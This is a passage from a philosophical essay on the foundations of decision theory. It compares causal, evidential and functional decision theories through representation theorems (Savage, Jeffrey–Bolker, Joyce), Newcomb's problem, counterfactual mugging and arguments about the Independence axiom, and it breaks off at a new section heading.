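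| | Box full | Box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are "full" and "empty", taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each, so it is better whatever their probabilities. If the states are "right" and "wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Savage's formula gives Eve's figures, 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for both. On either list, exactly one state must be true, and each act gives an outcome in every state. Savage's axioms apply once the agent has a list, but they don't determine which of the two to use.

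The usual advice is to choose states that the act doesn't affect. The philosopher Johanna Thoma describes states as conditions outside the agent's control. This advice would have stopped the student from treating "pass" and "fail" as her states, but it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem. Carl, who follows causal decision theory, says he can't control what is in the box but can control whether the prediction is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong. Eve, who follows evidential decision theory, gives a right prediction a probability of 0.99 conditional on either act, but her probability that the box is full is 0.99 conditional on taking one box and 0.01 conditional on taking both. Carl and Eve can each list states that don't depend on the act, but he means causal dependence and she means probabilistic dependence.

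Savage's formula can fit both agents if we use a finer list of four states, each specifying what the box would contain if the agent took one box and what it would contain if she took both. Carl gives all his probability to "full either way" and "empty either way". Giving those two states 0.01 each, and 0.98 to "full if I take one, empty if I take both", produces Eve's figures. The agents now disagree about the probabilities of the four states. Savage would find those probabilities from each agent's preferences among bets on the states, but settling such a bet would require deciding what the box would have contained if the agent had acted differently, which is the question in dispute.

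Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, looked for conditions under which a table of acts and states gives the causal answer. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, restates two conditions that Gibbard added to Savage's axioms:

- Definiteness of Outcome: for each act and each state, the agent is certain whether each thing she cares about would result if she did that act in that state.
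- Instrumental Act Independence: for each act and each state, the agent is certain that the state would obtain if she did the act exactly when it does in fact obtain.

Carl's list meets both conditions. He knows what each act would pay if the box is full, and he is certain that taking both boxes wouldn't change what is in it. The other list fails the second condition, because a prediction that is right when he takes one box would have been wrong if he had taken both.

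With these conditions added, Savage's formula gives each act's causal expected utility. But the conditions concern what the agent thinks would happen if she did each act, so the result assumes Carl's way of supposing acts. Joyce points out that the theorem no longer rests on preferences alone, and he thinks this is as it should be. Eve could instead add the condition that each state has the same probability conditional on every act. Savage's formula would then give each act's evidential expected utility, and "right" and "wrong" would be suitable states.

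Joyce would rather not build on Savage's theorem, partly because it depends on preferences about impossible acts. The theorem requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, including one that leaves her soaked by rain whether or not it rains.

### Ranking news

Richard Jeffrey's theory removes the dependence on the list of states. In this theory an act is a proposition, something that can be true or false, just as "it will rain" is. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The value of A is

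V(A) = P(C₁ given A) × V(A and C₁) + P(C₂ given A) × V(A and C₂) + …

where exactly one of the C's must be true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this formula. The agent's preferences reveal probabilities because the value of learning that one of two things is true is an average of their separate values. Suppose that learning she has won a holiday would be worth 10 to her, learning she has won a voucher would be worth 4, and she can't have won both. If learning that she has won one or the other is worth 8, two thirds of the way from 4 to 10, then she thinks the holiday is twice as likely as the voucher.

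Armendt (1986) notes in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* that Jeffrey's formula holds for any list of possibilities. In Newcomb's problem, a full box and a wrong prediction each have a probability of 0.01 conditional on taking both boxes, so that act has the same value whether the possibilities listed are a full or empty box or a right or wrong prediction.

The formula does this with conditional probabilities, which is how Eve supposes an act. Carl can accept everything Bolker proved, even though it seems to support evidential decision theory and Joyce calls the lack of an adequate theorem the main foundational weakness of the causal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals. Carl agrees that learning he was about to take one box would be wonderful news, because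 it would mean that the million is probably there. He takes both anyway, because taking one wouldn't put it there.

*Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) repeats Judea Pearl's example of someone who stops going to the doctor to avoid being diagnosed as sick. Learning that you will see a doctor tomorrow is bad news if it suggests that you are ill, but staying at home won't make you well. In Armendt's version of the smoking lesion problem, where cancer is worth −1,000, the news that the agent will smoke is worth about −738 to him, and the news that he will refrain about −260. Armendt accepts these as news values but still thinks the agent has no good reason to refrain.

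The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms describe a coherent ranking of news. They don't include the further claim that an agent should do whatever would be the best news, a claim that causal theorists reject.

### Can an agent have probabilities for her own acts?

Since Jeffrey treats acts as propositions, an agent in his theory has probabilities for her own acts. This causes trouble once she becomes certain that she will do A. Learning that she will do A is then no news, so A seems to have no more value than the status quo. Her other options have probability 0, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined.

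Jeffrey replied that the agent can compare her situation before and after she became certain. Joyce thinks this solves only part of the problem. Suppose the agent is sure to do A because A is better than B and B is better than C. She should still be able to say that B is better than C, but Jeffrey's formula gives her no value for either. Joyce therefore treats conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Functions called Rényi–Popper measures can give "the box is full" a probability conditional on taking one box even when the agent is certain to take both. She can then say that taking one box would be better news, although she has irrevocably decided against it.

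Some philosophers think that an agent shouldn't have probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977 by considering bets. This example is adapted from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of his argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*. An agent prefers B to A by 10 units of utility, and someone offers her a bet that she will do A. She would pay 90 for a bet with a prize of 101, because the net gain of 11 would make A the better act, and she would then do A and collect. She would refuse to pay 1 for a prize of 10, because a net gain of 9 is too small to make her do A. She accepts the bet with the worse odds and rejects the one with the better odds, so she regards no odds as fair. If a probability is a willingness to bet at certain odds, she has no probability for A.

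In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek denies that probabilities are betting odds. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying. A bet can change the probability of what is bet on, and a bet on one's own choice is an obvious example.

Hájek discusses a different argument from Isaac Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Levi argues that a rational agent who assigns probabilities to her acts must be certain that she will choose rationally, so she gives every irrational option a probability of 0. He concludes that those options aren't available to her, which leaves the principles of rational choice with nothing to exclude. Hájek replies that a rational agent can doubt her own rationality, and that even if she doesn't, she may not yet know which option is rational. He adds that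 she can be sure she won't drink a shot of petrol with dinner and still be able to drink it. These replies are convincing, and Rabinowicz also rejects the ban on such probabilities.

Spohn also argues that these probabilities would have no use, since an agent needs to know only how good each act is. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a 2002 passage in which he says that act probabilities "wash out" of the calculation in both causal and evidential decision theory. For example, if Eve doubles her probability of taking one box, she also doubles her probability of taking one box and finding it full, so the ratio between them stays the same.

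Carl's calculations are more complicated, because his probability that the box is full depends on what he expects to do. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't affect his choice. But suppose that a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put a million dollars in one of two boxes, choosing the one she expected him to leave. If Carl is 90% confident that he will take the left box, his probability that the money is in the right one is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so he prefers the right box. As he becomes confident that he will take the right box, he starts to prefer the left. Hájek argues that causal decision theory needs act probabilities when an agent's acts are correlated with facts she can't influence. He also describes Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent repeatedly raises her probability for options that look better than average until the probabilities settle. Carl's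 probabilities would settle at one half for each box.

Copy problems make the ban harder to accept. Hájek considers someone who believes that his twin will choose as he does. Any probability this person gave to the twin's choice would also be his probability for his own, so the ban prohibits both. Carl would then have no probability c that his copy cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, and so no lottery for either act. He could still defect, since defecting is better whatever the copy does. In the vaccine game he would have no basis for choosing, because the value of each button depends on which button he thinks the other copy will press. Hájek also imagines knowing that you are one of two people without knowing which. A probability for what either person will do might be a probability for your own act, so to be sure of obeying the ban you would have to assign no probability to what either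 will do.

Eve could manage without act probabilities if she treated conditional probabilities as basic. But Rabinowicz notes that she would have to leave some of them undefined. She needs the probability that the box is full given each act, which is 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both. If she also believed that she would take one box with probability 0.99 given that it is full, and 0.01 given that it is empty, the four figures would imply that she takes one box with probability 0.5. Jeffrey's original theory doesn't allow such gaps, so its axioms would need to be considerably weaker.

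### Theorems about suppositions

Armendt wanted a theorem for causal decision theory that would put it on an equal footing with Jeffrey's theory. He started from Peter Fishburn's work on the utility of an act under a hypothesis, which let him compare an act's utility with its utility on the hypothesis that the agent does it. For Carl, taking both boxes has less utility on the hypothesis that he takes both, because his taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Armendt treats such a difference as a sign that the agent needs a better list of states.

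Armendt's main condition, Value Screening in Joyce's terms, is that within each state the agent must be indifferent between an act and the same act on the hypothesis that she does it. The states "full" and "empty" meet this condition, because once Carl supposes that the box is full, also supposing that he takes both tells him nothing more about what he would get. The state "the prediction is right" fails it, because the box might be full if we suppose only that the prediction is right, but it is empty if we also suppose that he takes both. Armendt shows that with a suitable list of states, the formula matches the causal one, in which the states' probabilities don't depend on the act.

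Unlike Gibbard's conditions, Value Screening doesn't mention what would happen if the agent acted differently, so Joyce doubts that it captures causation, though he leaves the possibility open. He objects more strongly to Fishburn's axioms, which require acts that could outweigh any good or bad event. For example, there would have to be something you could do that would make you prefer an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes to a thousand years of peace and happiness. Even without these problems, the theorem would need an agent who values an act separately from the hypothesis that she does it, which Carl does but Eve sees no reason to do.

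Joyce's own theorem starts from two rankings under suppositions, one of likelihood and one of preference. The likelihood ranking compares, for example, rain supposing a storm with snow supposing a frost. Joyce writes P(X ∥ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C, and requires a supposition function to satisfy three conditions.

- Coherence: for each supposition C, the values of P(X ∥ C) obey the ordinary laws of probability.
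- Certainty: P(C ∥ C) = 1, so whatever the agent supposes is certain under that supposition.
- Regularity: P(X ∥ C) is at least as great as P(X and C), the probability the agent already gives to X and C both being true.

These conditions allow a wide range of probabilities when an agent faces a copy of herself. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, 2 if only she defects and −1 if only she cooperates. Suppose she is certain that she and her copy will act alike, and thinks they are equally likely to cooperate or defect. Her probability that both cooperate is then 0.5. By Regularity, the probability that the copy cooperates can be anything from 0.5 to 1 on the supposition that she cooperates, and anything from 0 to 0.5 on the supposition that she defects. Cooperating and defecting could therefore each be worth anything from 0 to 1.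 At the extremes, Eve values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 0, while Carl values cooperating at 0 and defecting at 1.

If the agent is already certain that both will defect, the conditions fix the value of defecting at 0, so Carl and Eve agree about the act they are sure to do. The conditions still allow cooperating to have any value from −1 (Carl's figure) to 1 (Eve's).

Joyce proves that if the two rankings satisfy seven axioms, exactly one supposition function fits the likelihood ranking, and there are utilities that fit the preference ranking, unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The value of an act A is the average utility of the fully described possibilities, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition of A. The axioms require that the agent's rankings under each single supposition be coherent in roughly Bolker's sense,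 and that supposing something never change how much the agent likes a fully described possibility.

Evidential and causal theorists then each add a constraint on the likelihood ranking. The evidential constraint makes P(X ∥ C) equal to the ordinary conditional probability wherever that is defined, and extends it to suppositions with probability 0. The causal constraint makes the ranking follow the agent's confidence in conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, the opaque box would be full". In the simplest case, either this conditional or "if I took both boxes, the opaque box would not be full" must be true. X is then more likely supposing C than Y is supposing D exactly when the agent is more confident that X would be true if C were true than that Y would be true if D were true. Joyce allows causal theorists to add stronger requirements if their account of causation requires them.

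He concludes that the two theories share an account of value. Both rank acts by how good the news of them would be, but they disagree about the point of view from which to judge it. Eve judges an act as if she had learned that she would do it, and Carl judges it as if he had brought it about. This strongly supports the deflationary view, because the same preference axioms cover both agents and only the extra constraint on suppositions separates them.

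The transparent version of Newcomb's problem suggests a qualification to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that this theorem also fits functional decision theory. Suppose Fiona, who follows that theory, sees that the large box is full and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Her probability that the box is full and she takes both is 0.5. But if she supposes that her procedure returns "both", her probability that the box is full is only 0.01, which violates Regularity. She can satisfy Regularity by using the probabilities she had before she looked. The axiom therefore rules out some assignments of probabilities, but it doesn't decide between Carl's and Eve's.

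### Reading beliefs from preferences

A theorem might still show which suppositions an agent uses, even if it can't show which she should use. Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, recover an agent's causal beliefs from her preferences among interventions, which are acts that set some feature of the world to a particular value. Their example is the Federal Reserve setting interest rates. A high rate keeps inflation low but lowers employment unless the economy is growing fast. A low rate gives high inflation and high employment. If high employment is worth 2 and high inflation is worth −1, a low rate is worth 1, and a high rate is worth 2 with fast growth and 0 without it. The Fed should choose a high rate if its probability of fast growth is above one half.

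Halpern and Piermont reason in the other direction, from preferences to causal beliefs. Suppose the Fed is indifferent between raising the rate and raising it while also forcing inflation to be low. If it cares about inflation, it must think that raising the rate would make inflation low anyway. Preferences of this kind satisfy five axioms if and only if some set of causal equations, probabilities for the background conditions and utilities fits those preferences. One axiom rules out causal loops, and another ensures that setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing else. The equations are unique only if the agent's preferences distinguish every possible effect. If someone doesn't care whether a dial ends up at 1 or 2, her preferences don't show which result she expects.

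We can learn a great deal from the result about an agent whose options are interventions. But intervening is one of the standard ways to define causal supposition, so treating acts as interventions already assumes Carl's rule. An observer who treated Eve's acts as interventions, and knew only that she prefers one box to two, could explain this preference by saying that she thinks her choice fills the box, although she doesn't think so.

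Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues make the same assumption in what they call a causal version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. They say that in the classical theorem an act's consequences have ordinary conditional probabilities, and they replace these with probabilities given an intervention. For an agent who doesn't know the causal structure, they average over the possible structures. But the classical theorem contains neither kind of probability, because it is about preferences among lotteries and doesn't mention acts.

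In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), the economist Edi Karni allows probabilities to depend on the act without starting from interventions. He considers plans that pair an action with a bet. Someone who gets a worrying cholesterol result might go on a diet and also buy health insurance. The diet affects the probability of a heart attack, and the insurance is in effect a bet on whether one happens. Karni derives a separate set of probabilities for each action by comparing the bets a person wants alongside it. In Newcomb's problem, the bet could be a ticket that pays $100 if the box is full. Eve would value the ticket at $99 when she pairs it with taking one box and at $1 when she pairs it with taking both. Carl would value it the same in both cases. Karni has in mind actions that influence the events being bet on, but his method could reveal Eve's probabilities as well as Carl's.

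Karni also argues that Savage's probabilities depend on a convention. Suppose a person's choices fit a probability of 0.6 for rain, with each prize equally valuable in any weather. They fit a probability of one third just as well if differences between prizes matter three times as much in rain. The weights for rain and no rain are in the ratio 3 to 2 in both cases, so both descriptions predict the same choices. Savage's formula assumes that the weather doesn't affect the value of a prize, and nothing in the person's choices could confirm this.

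Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation need not describe an agent's mind. They imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his own preferences unchanged. A theorem that works from preferences would still assign him his old probabilities and utilities. Connecting the representation with what he now believes would require a further claim about psychology.

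Deriving probabilities from preferences does not settle how an agent should suppose her acts, because Carl and Eve can each have coherent preferences that fit their own rule. A theorem supports one rule over the other only if it takes some further idea as primitive, using it without deriving it. For causal decision theory, this can be a belief about what would happen if the agent acted differently, or the idea of an intervention. For evidential decision theory, it is the principle that choice should follow the value of news. A theorem for Fiona would have to start from likelihoods on the supposition that her decision procedure returns a given answer, including answers it could not return.

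## Can ranking lotteries be separated from assigning them to acts?

Joyce's theorem gives causal and evidential decision theory the same preference axioms, which suggests that an agent can rank lotteries without first deciding how to suppose her acts. But the theorem concerns a single choice, and many decisions come in stages. An agent who learns something between stages also has to decide how closely she should follow her earlier plan.

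A full decision theory therefore needs a way to rank lotteries, a supposition rule, and a way to relate choices made at different times. An agent might decide afresh at every stage, or predict what she will later want and plan around it. She might choose a plan and carry it out whatever she later wants, or choose a whole policy as she would have before observing anything. A theory can combine any ranking, any supposition rule and any way of relating choices over time, but some combinations lead an agent to defeat her own purposes. If a supposition rule that suits copy problems works badly with expected utility, that counts against the deflationary view.

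### A payment for a prize that never came

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she pays the agent $Z, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and sees that the coin has landed tails.

An agent who considers only what can still happen refuses, because paying costs $100 and gains her nothing. An agent who chooses policies in advance compares two lotteries. Paying on tails gives an even chance of winning $Z or losing $100, and refusing gives $0 for certain. If she maximises expected money, she values the policy of paying at 0.5 × Z − 0.5 × 100, so she pays whenever Z is above 100.

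The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a different way of ranking lotteries, called risk-weighted expected utility. For a lottery with two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worse outcome and adds the difference in utility between the two, multiplied by a weight that depends on the better outcome's probability. If the weight equals the probability, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might square the probability, so an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 0.25. Paying is then worth −100 + 0.25 × (Z + 100), which is positive only when Z is above 300.

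| Z = 250 | Pay on tails | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 75 | 0 | Pay |
| Risk-weighted, probability squared | −12.5 | 0 | Refuse |

These two agents use the same supposition rule and give each policy the same lottery, but they choose differently because they rank the lotteries differently. So a supposition rule doesn't determine a choice without a ranking. The deflationary view can easily accept this. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, Eve and Carl ranked lotteries alike but disagreed about which ones they faced.

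An expected utility maximiser would also refuse at Z = 250 if losing $100 would hurt her more than winning $250 would help, so refusing doesn't by itself violate the axioms. To show that the squaring rule violates Independence, we need a pair of choices. If Rosa follows the rule, with utility equal to dollars, and can have either $40 for certain or a coin toss for $120 or nothing, the toss is worth 0.25 × 120 = 30 to her, so she prefers the $40. We can then mix each option with $120, so that she gets $120 with probability one half and her chosen option otherwise.

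| | Alone | Mixed equally with $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | 40 | 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 60 |
| Toss for $120 or nothing | 0.25 × 120 = 30 | 0.5625 × 120 = 67.5 |

Her preference reverses, which Independence forbids. No utilities for $0, $40 and $120 could fit both preferences.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

Rosa's preferences reverse when the mixture unfolds in stages. Suppose a first coin gives her $120 on heads, and on tails she chooses between the $40 and the toss. Before the first coin lands, she values the plan of taking the toss on tails at 67.5 and the plan of taking the $40 at 60, so she prefers the toss. Once it lands tails, she can no longer win the $120 from heads, and she prefers the $40. An expected utility maximiser with ordinary chances doesn't reverse in this way, because the value of a plan is the average of the values of its continuations, so the best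 plan contains the best continuations.

The economist Peter Hammond built an argument for expected utility on cases like this, first published in 1988. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, considers a rule that marks one or more options as acceptable at every choice point in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events like cousin_it's. The argument has three main premises:

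- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every logically possible finite decision tree with the relevant consequences.
- Consistency in subtrees: at any choice point, the rule accepts the same options whether that point is part of a larger tree or the start of a new one.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

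Rosa can't satisfy all three. Consistency requires her to choose on tails as she would if someone simply offered her the $40 or the toss, so she takes the $40. In the two-stage tree she therefore gets an even chance of $120 or $40. A second tree has one choice, made at the start, between that lottery and a 0.75 chance of $120. The same lotteries are available in both trees, so consequentialism requires her to end up with the first lottery again. But she prefers the second, which she values at 67.5.

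Hammond proved that the three premises require a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies Independence. They don't quite require expected utility, because an agent could care first about the chance of the best outcome and use the chance of the second best only to break ties, and no utilities can represent that ranking. A further premise, that acceptable choices don't change abruptly as probabilities vary slightly, excludes such agents. Completeness follows simply because the rule always accepts at least one option. A comment on a summary of the 1988 paper published by Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, points out that an agent who found two options incomparable and picked arbitrarily would behave just like one who found them equally good.

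The theorem links the ranking of lotteries to choices over time. It doesn't link either to a supposition rule, because Hammond's trees specify a probability for every chance event and a consequence for every endpoint, so each strategy already has a lottery. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit into such a tree as it stands, because what the agent receives on heads depends on what she would have done on tails.

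It does show why an agent who chooses policies in advance may reject consistency in subtrees. When such an agent sees tails, she can only pay $100 or keep it. She would keep it if offered that choice on its own, but with Z at 250 she pays, so her choice depends on a branch that the coin has already ruled out. Yet she ranks her policies by expected money, which satisfies Independence. She has given up a premise of Hammond's argument for the axiom, but that gives her no reason to violate the axiom.

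A LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, goes further and argues that agents should drop the axiom too. It appeals to resolute choice, a theory that Edward McClennen published in 1990. A resolute agent evaluates the whole tree, picks the best plan and carries it out, so a resolute Rosa takes the toss on tails because that was her plan. In the comments, Elliott Thornley summarises an objection by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. If Rosa prefers the $40 when the time comes, keeping to the plan means acting against her preference. If she changes her preference to fit the plan, she is no longer defending the preferences she started with. The post's author replies that an agent's preferences may have been about the whole course of events all along, in which case they don't change on tails.

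Hammond would disagree, because he argues that an earlier recommendation gives the agent no reason to follow it once she reaches the choice, unless she cares about keeping her resolutions. In that case, the consequences should include whether she kept them. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he lets the agent revise her plan at every point and counts only the moves she actually makes, so her behaviour is consistent by construction even though her plans often aren't. This is reasonable for an agent who can't bind herself, but it begs the question against one who acts as she does on tails because of the policy she would have chosen before the toss.

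*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) describes a tree in which an agent who breaks Independence and does decide afresh ends up with a worse version of something she could have had. In an example with Rosa's preferences, a fair coin could decide which of two choices she gets.

| | Preferred option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
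| Heads | 0.5 chance of $40, otherwise nothing (worth 10) | 0.25 chance of $120, otherwise nothing (worth 7.5) |
| Tails | 0.75 chance of $120, otherwise nothing (worth 67.5) | Even chance of $120 or $40 (worth 60) |

Rosa would pay $1 for the preferred option in either case. But across both outcomes of the coin toss, always taking the preferred option gives her $120 with probability 3/8, $40 with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 3/8. Always taking the other option gives her the same lottery, so she is certain to pay $1 and gets nothing for it. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan when she prefers another that is available to her at that point. If Rosa is resolute, she rejects this assumption and doesn't pay the $1. Gustafsson also concedes that the versions of Independence strong enough to prove expected utility need notably stronger assumptions than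 this argument does.

### Where the supposition rule gets involved

The value of information does depend on both the ranking and the supposition rule. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under ordinary conditions, an expected utility maximiser never has a reason to avoid free information. Rosa does have a reason, because seeing the first coin would change her choice. If she must choose before seeing it, she takes the toss and values her prospects at 67.5. If she sees it first and decides afresh, she will take the $40 on tails, which makes her prospects worth 60. She would therefore pay up to $7.50 not to look.

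Eve, who ranks lotteries by expected utility, would pay $100,000 not to see inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Carl ranks lotteries as Eve does and would pay nothing to stay ignorant, so Eve's aversion to information comes from her supposition rule, whereas Rosa's comes from her ranking. Anyone who thinks free information should never be unwelcome therefore can't accept expected utility together with every supposition rule. That view gives them a reason to change Eve's supposition rule, but no reason to change her ranking.

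Randomising provides another connection between ranking lotteries and assigning them to acts. When a predictor will punish whichever act an agent settles on, some causal decision theorists advise her to toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The usual argument for this advice relies on expected utility, under which any mixture of two equally good acts is just as good as either, so the agent has no reason to abandon the coin. Rosa, however, is indifferent between $30 for certain and a toss for $120 or nothing, but values an equal mixture of the two at only 22.5. The causal decision theorists' solution therefore also depends on how the agent ranks lotteries.

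These results limit how freely one can combine the parts of a decision theory, but they don't yet give an expected utility maximiser a reason to rank lotteries differently when someone copies her.

### Caring about what might have happened

A doubt about Independence can arise without copies. Dai raised the worry about copies in 2009 and recalls, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, that Nesov soon extended it to uncertainty in general, on the grounds that possible worlds can in effect trade with one another. Dai's updateless decision theory followed two months later. It still maximised expected utility over uncertainty about mathematics, but Dai called this a placeholder and says the problem remains open.

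In a 2022 comment that the post quotes, Garrabrant went further and called the whole concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. Garrabrant thinks every argument for utility assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the worlds in which the observation came out differently. Updateless agents keep caring about those worlds, so on this view the arguments don't apply to them.

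Counterfactual mugging contains a trade of the kind Nesov describes, because a payment on tails secures a prize on heads. But this connection between the worlds affects which lottery each policy gets. Once the lottery includes both the payment and the prize, the agent can rank it by expected utility. An agent threatens Independence only if she cares about the combination of what happens in different worlds, so that a loss in one makes up for a gain in another.

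A couple choosing where to live might do this. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like best and Alice likes no more than Boston. Suppose that, to compromise fairly, they calculate each person's expected utility for each option and choose the option for which the product of the two is highest. The utilities are only for illustration.

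| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.12 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The last two rows give California a utility of 1 for Alice and 10 for Bob. If California isn't a possibility, the couple choose Boston. If it is, they plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the chance of California already favours Bob. Their preferences violate Independence, but nobody can charge them for changing their minds, because they keep to the plan when the job does fall through.

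One reply is that a couple isn't an agent, and the product is a procedure for settling a conflict between two people. Each of them may satisfy the axioms, but there is no reason to expect a fair procedure to behave like one person's preferences. That is a good answer for Alice and Bob, but a single person can also have competing concerns and want to treat them fairly. If she is right to do so, rationality doesn't require Independence. A weaker form of the deflationary view still holds, since her reason for breaking the axiom doesn't involve copies. The theorem would still be true, but it would cover fewer rational agents than its defenders suppose.

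### The price of redescribing outcomes

Another reply is that the couple's outcomes are described incompletely. Perhaps "Atlanta after Bob nearly got California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", and they may value it differently. The vaccine game needed a similar correction, since "I receive vaccine A" left out the other copy. Defining an outcome to include everything the agent cares about, as *Money-Pump Arguments* also does, encourages adding such details.

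Nothing in this definition rules out redescribing the outcomes. Suppose every outcome includes which option the agent took and which others were available. We can then give a utility of 1 to every outcome of an option she takes from that set, and 0 to all the rest, so that each option she takes has an expected utility of 1 and each option she rejects has 0. This works for Eve, Carl, Rosa and someone who always picks the option nearest the door. If defenders of the theorem may describe outcomes like this, it is unremarkable that expected utility survives copying, because it would do so whatever the agent chose.

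Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine this strategy at length. They quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's warning that without constraints on how people interpret consequences, the theory becomes empty both as a description and as a norm. One of their examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when offered only the small and the medium. No fixed ranking of the pieces fits both choices, but for someone who wants to be polite, taking the medium piece may be a different outcome when it is the largest on offer than when it is the second-largest.

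Philosophers have proposed several restrictions on such distinctions. For John Broome, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A proposal drawn from James Dreier requires that the agent actually prefer one. A third, drawn from Philip Pettit, requires that they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin find the proposal based on Dreier the most useful. Broome's could attribute the guest's choice to politeness even if politeness played no part in it. But the proposal based on Dreier depends on the agent's actual preferences, which are hard to check in a complicated case. The guest can easily tell us about politeness, but a person choosing among Allais's tickets may never have thought about how a theorist would divide up the outcomes.

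Baccelli and Mongin also raise an objection that none of these proposals meets. Under the regret defence of the Allais choices, L1 and L3 no longer pay the same on ticket 1, so Independence permits the common preferences only because it no longer connects the two choices. The defence is also selective about regret, since someone who took the sure $2,400 might regret missing the $2,500 on tickets 2–34. They therefore ask for a worked-out theory of the new feature, which should imply the disputed choice. They find that theories of regret and disappointment can either keep the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both.

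Schwarz is more willing to keep expected utility and constrain the utility function instead. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has recast Buchak's risk-weighted model in this way. Such a theory can have content, since a definite claim about how much worse disappointment makes an outcome will rule out some choices. That content comes from the claim about disappointment, with very little from the axioms alone.

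Hammond accepts that consequentialism becomes a tautology if consequences can include anything, and says it has meaning only once someone specifies which consequences count. The same is true of the claim that expected utility survives copying. The agent should therefore describe outcomes the same way in every problem she faces, without adding to the description to accommodate an awkward-looking choice. There should also be evidence that she cares about each distinction, other than the choice it is supposed to explain. And an outcome shouldn't include its own probability or the lottery it came from. Otherwise, mixing a lottery with something else changes all its outcomes, and Independence can't relate preferences between the mixtures to preferences between the original lotteries.

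Felt regret can pass these tests, because a feeling is an event in the world. To check whether felt regret explains the Allais choices, a commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* suggests giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the result, so that the chooser can't be disappointed by it. Another commenter reports that they would still make the usual Allais choices. One person's answer proves little, but an experiment of this kind could show that some people care about the shape of the lottery itself.

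The global outcomes in the vaccine game pass more easily. Which vaccine each copy receives is an ordinary fact about the world, and we could test whether the agent cares about it by offering her the results directly, with no uncertainty about who she is. She would choose one dose of each vaccine over two doses of the same one. Given that preference and the odds, maximizing expected utility requires pressing button C, so we aren't redescribing the outcomes just to excuse her choice. The outcome "C having been pressed" fails because the only evidence that she cares about it is that she presses C.

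Preferences for fair lotteries are a harder case for the deflationary view. In a familiar example, a parent with one car to give would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either child. The same problem arises when an agent has one dose of vaccine for two copies. If she is indifferent about which copy gets the dose, Independence requires her to be indifferent about tossing for it, yet she may prefer the toss. If she values the fact that a fair toss took place, she can satisfy the axiom, because a toss is an event and can be part of an outcome. But if she cares that each copy had a chance, she cares about the lottery itself, and no acceptable description of the outcomes will make her preferences fit the axiom. The same distinction applies to the parent.

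## Can results or money pumps show which probabilities are right?

Eve, Carl and Fiona, who follow evidential, causal and functional decision theory, can all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one agent's probabilities to another's. Philosophers have therefore tried other tests, asking which agents end up richest, whether a trader could exploit an agent, whether an agent would choose to keep her own decision rule, and whether she would ever avoid free information. Each test compares the outcome of one act with the outcome that another act has, or would have had. That comparison also requires probabilities, so the test is circular if those are the probabilities in dispute.

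### Who ends up richer?

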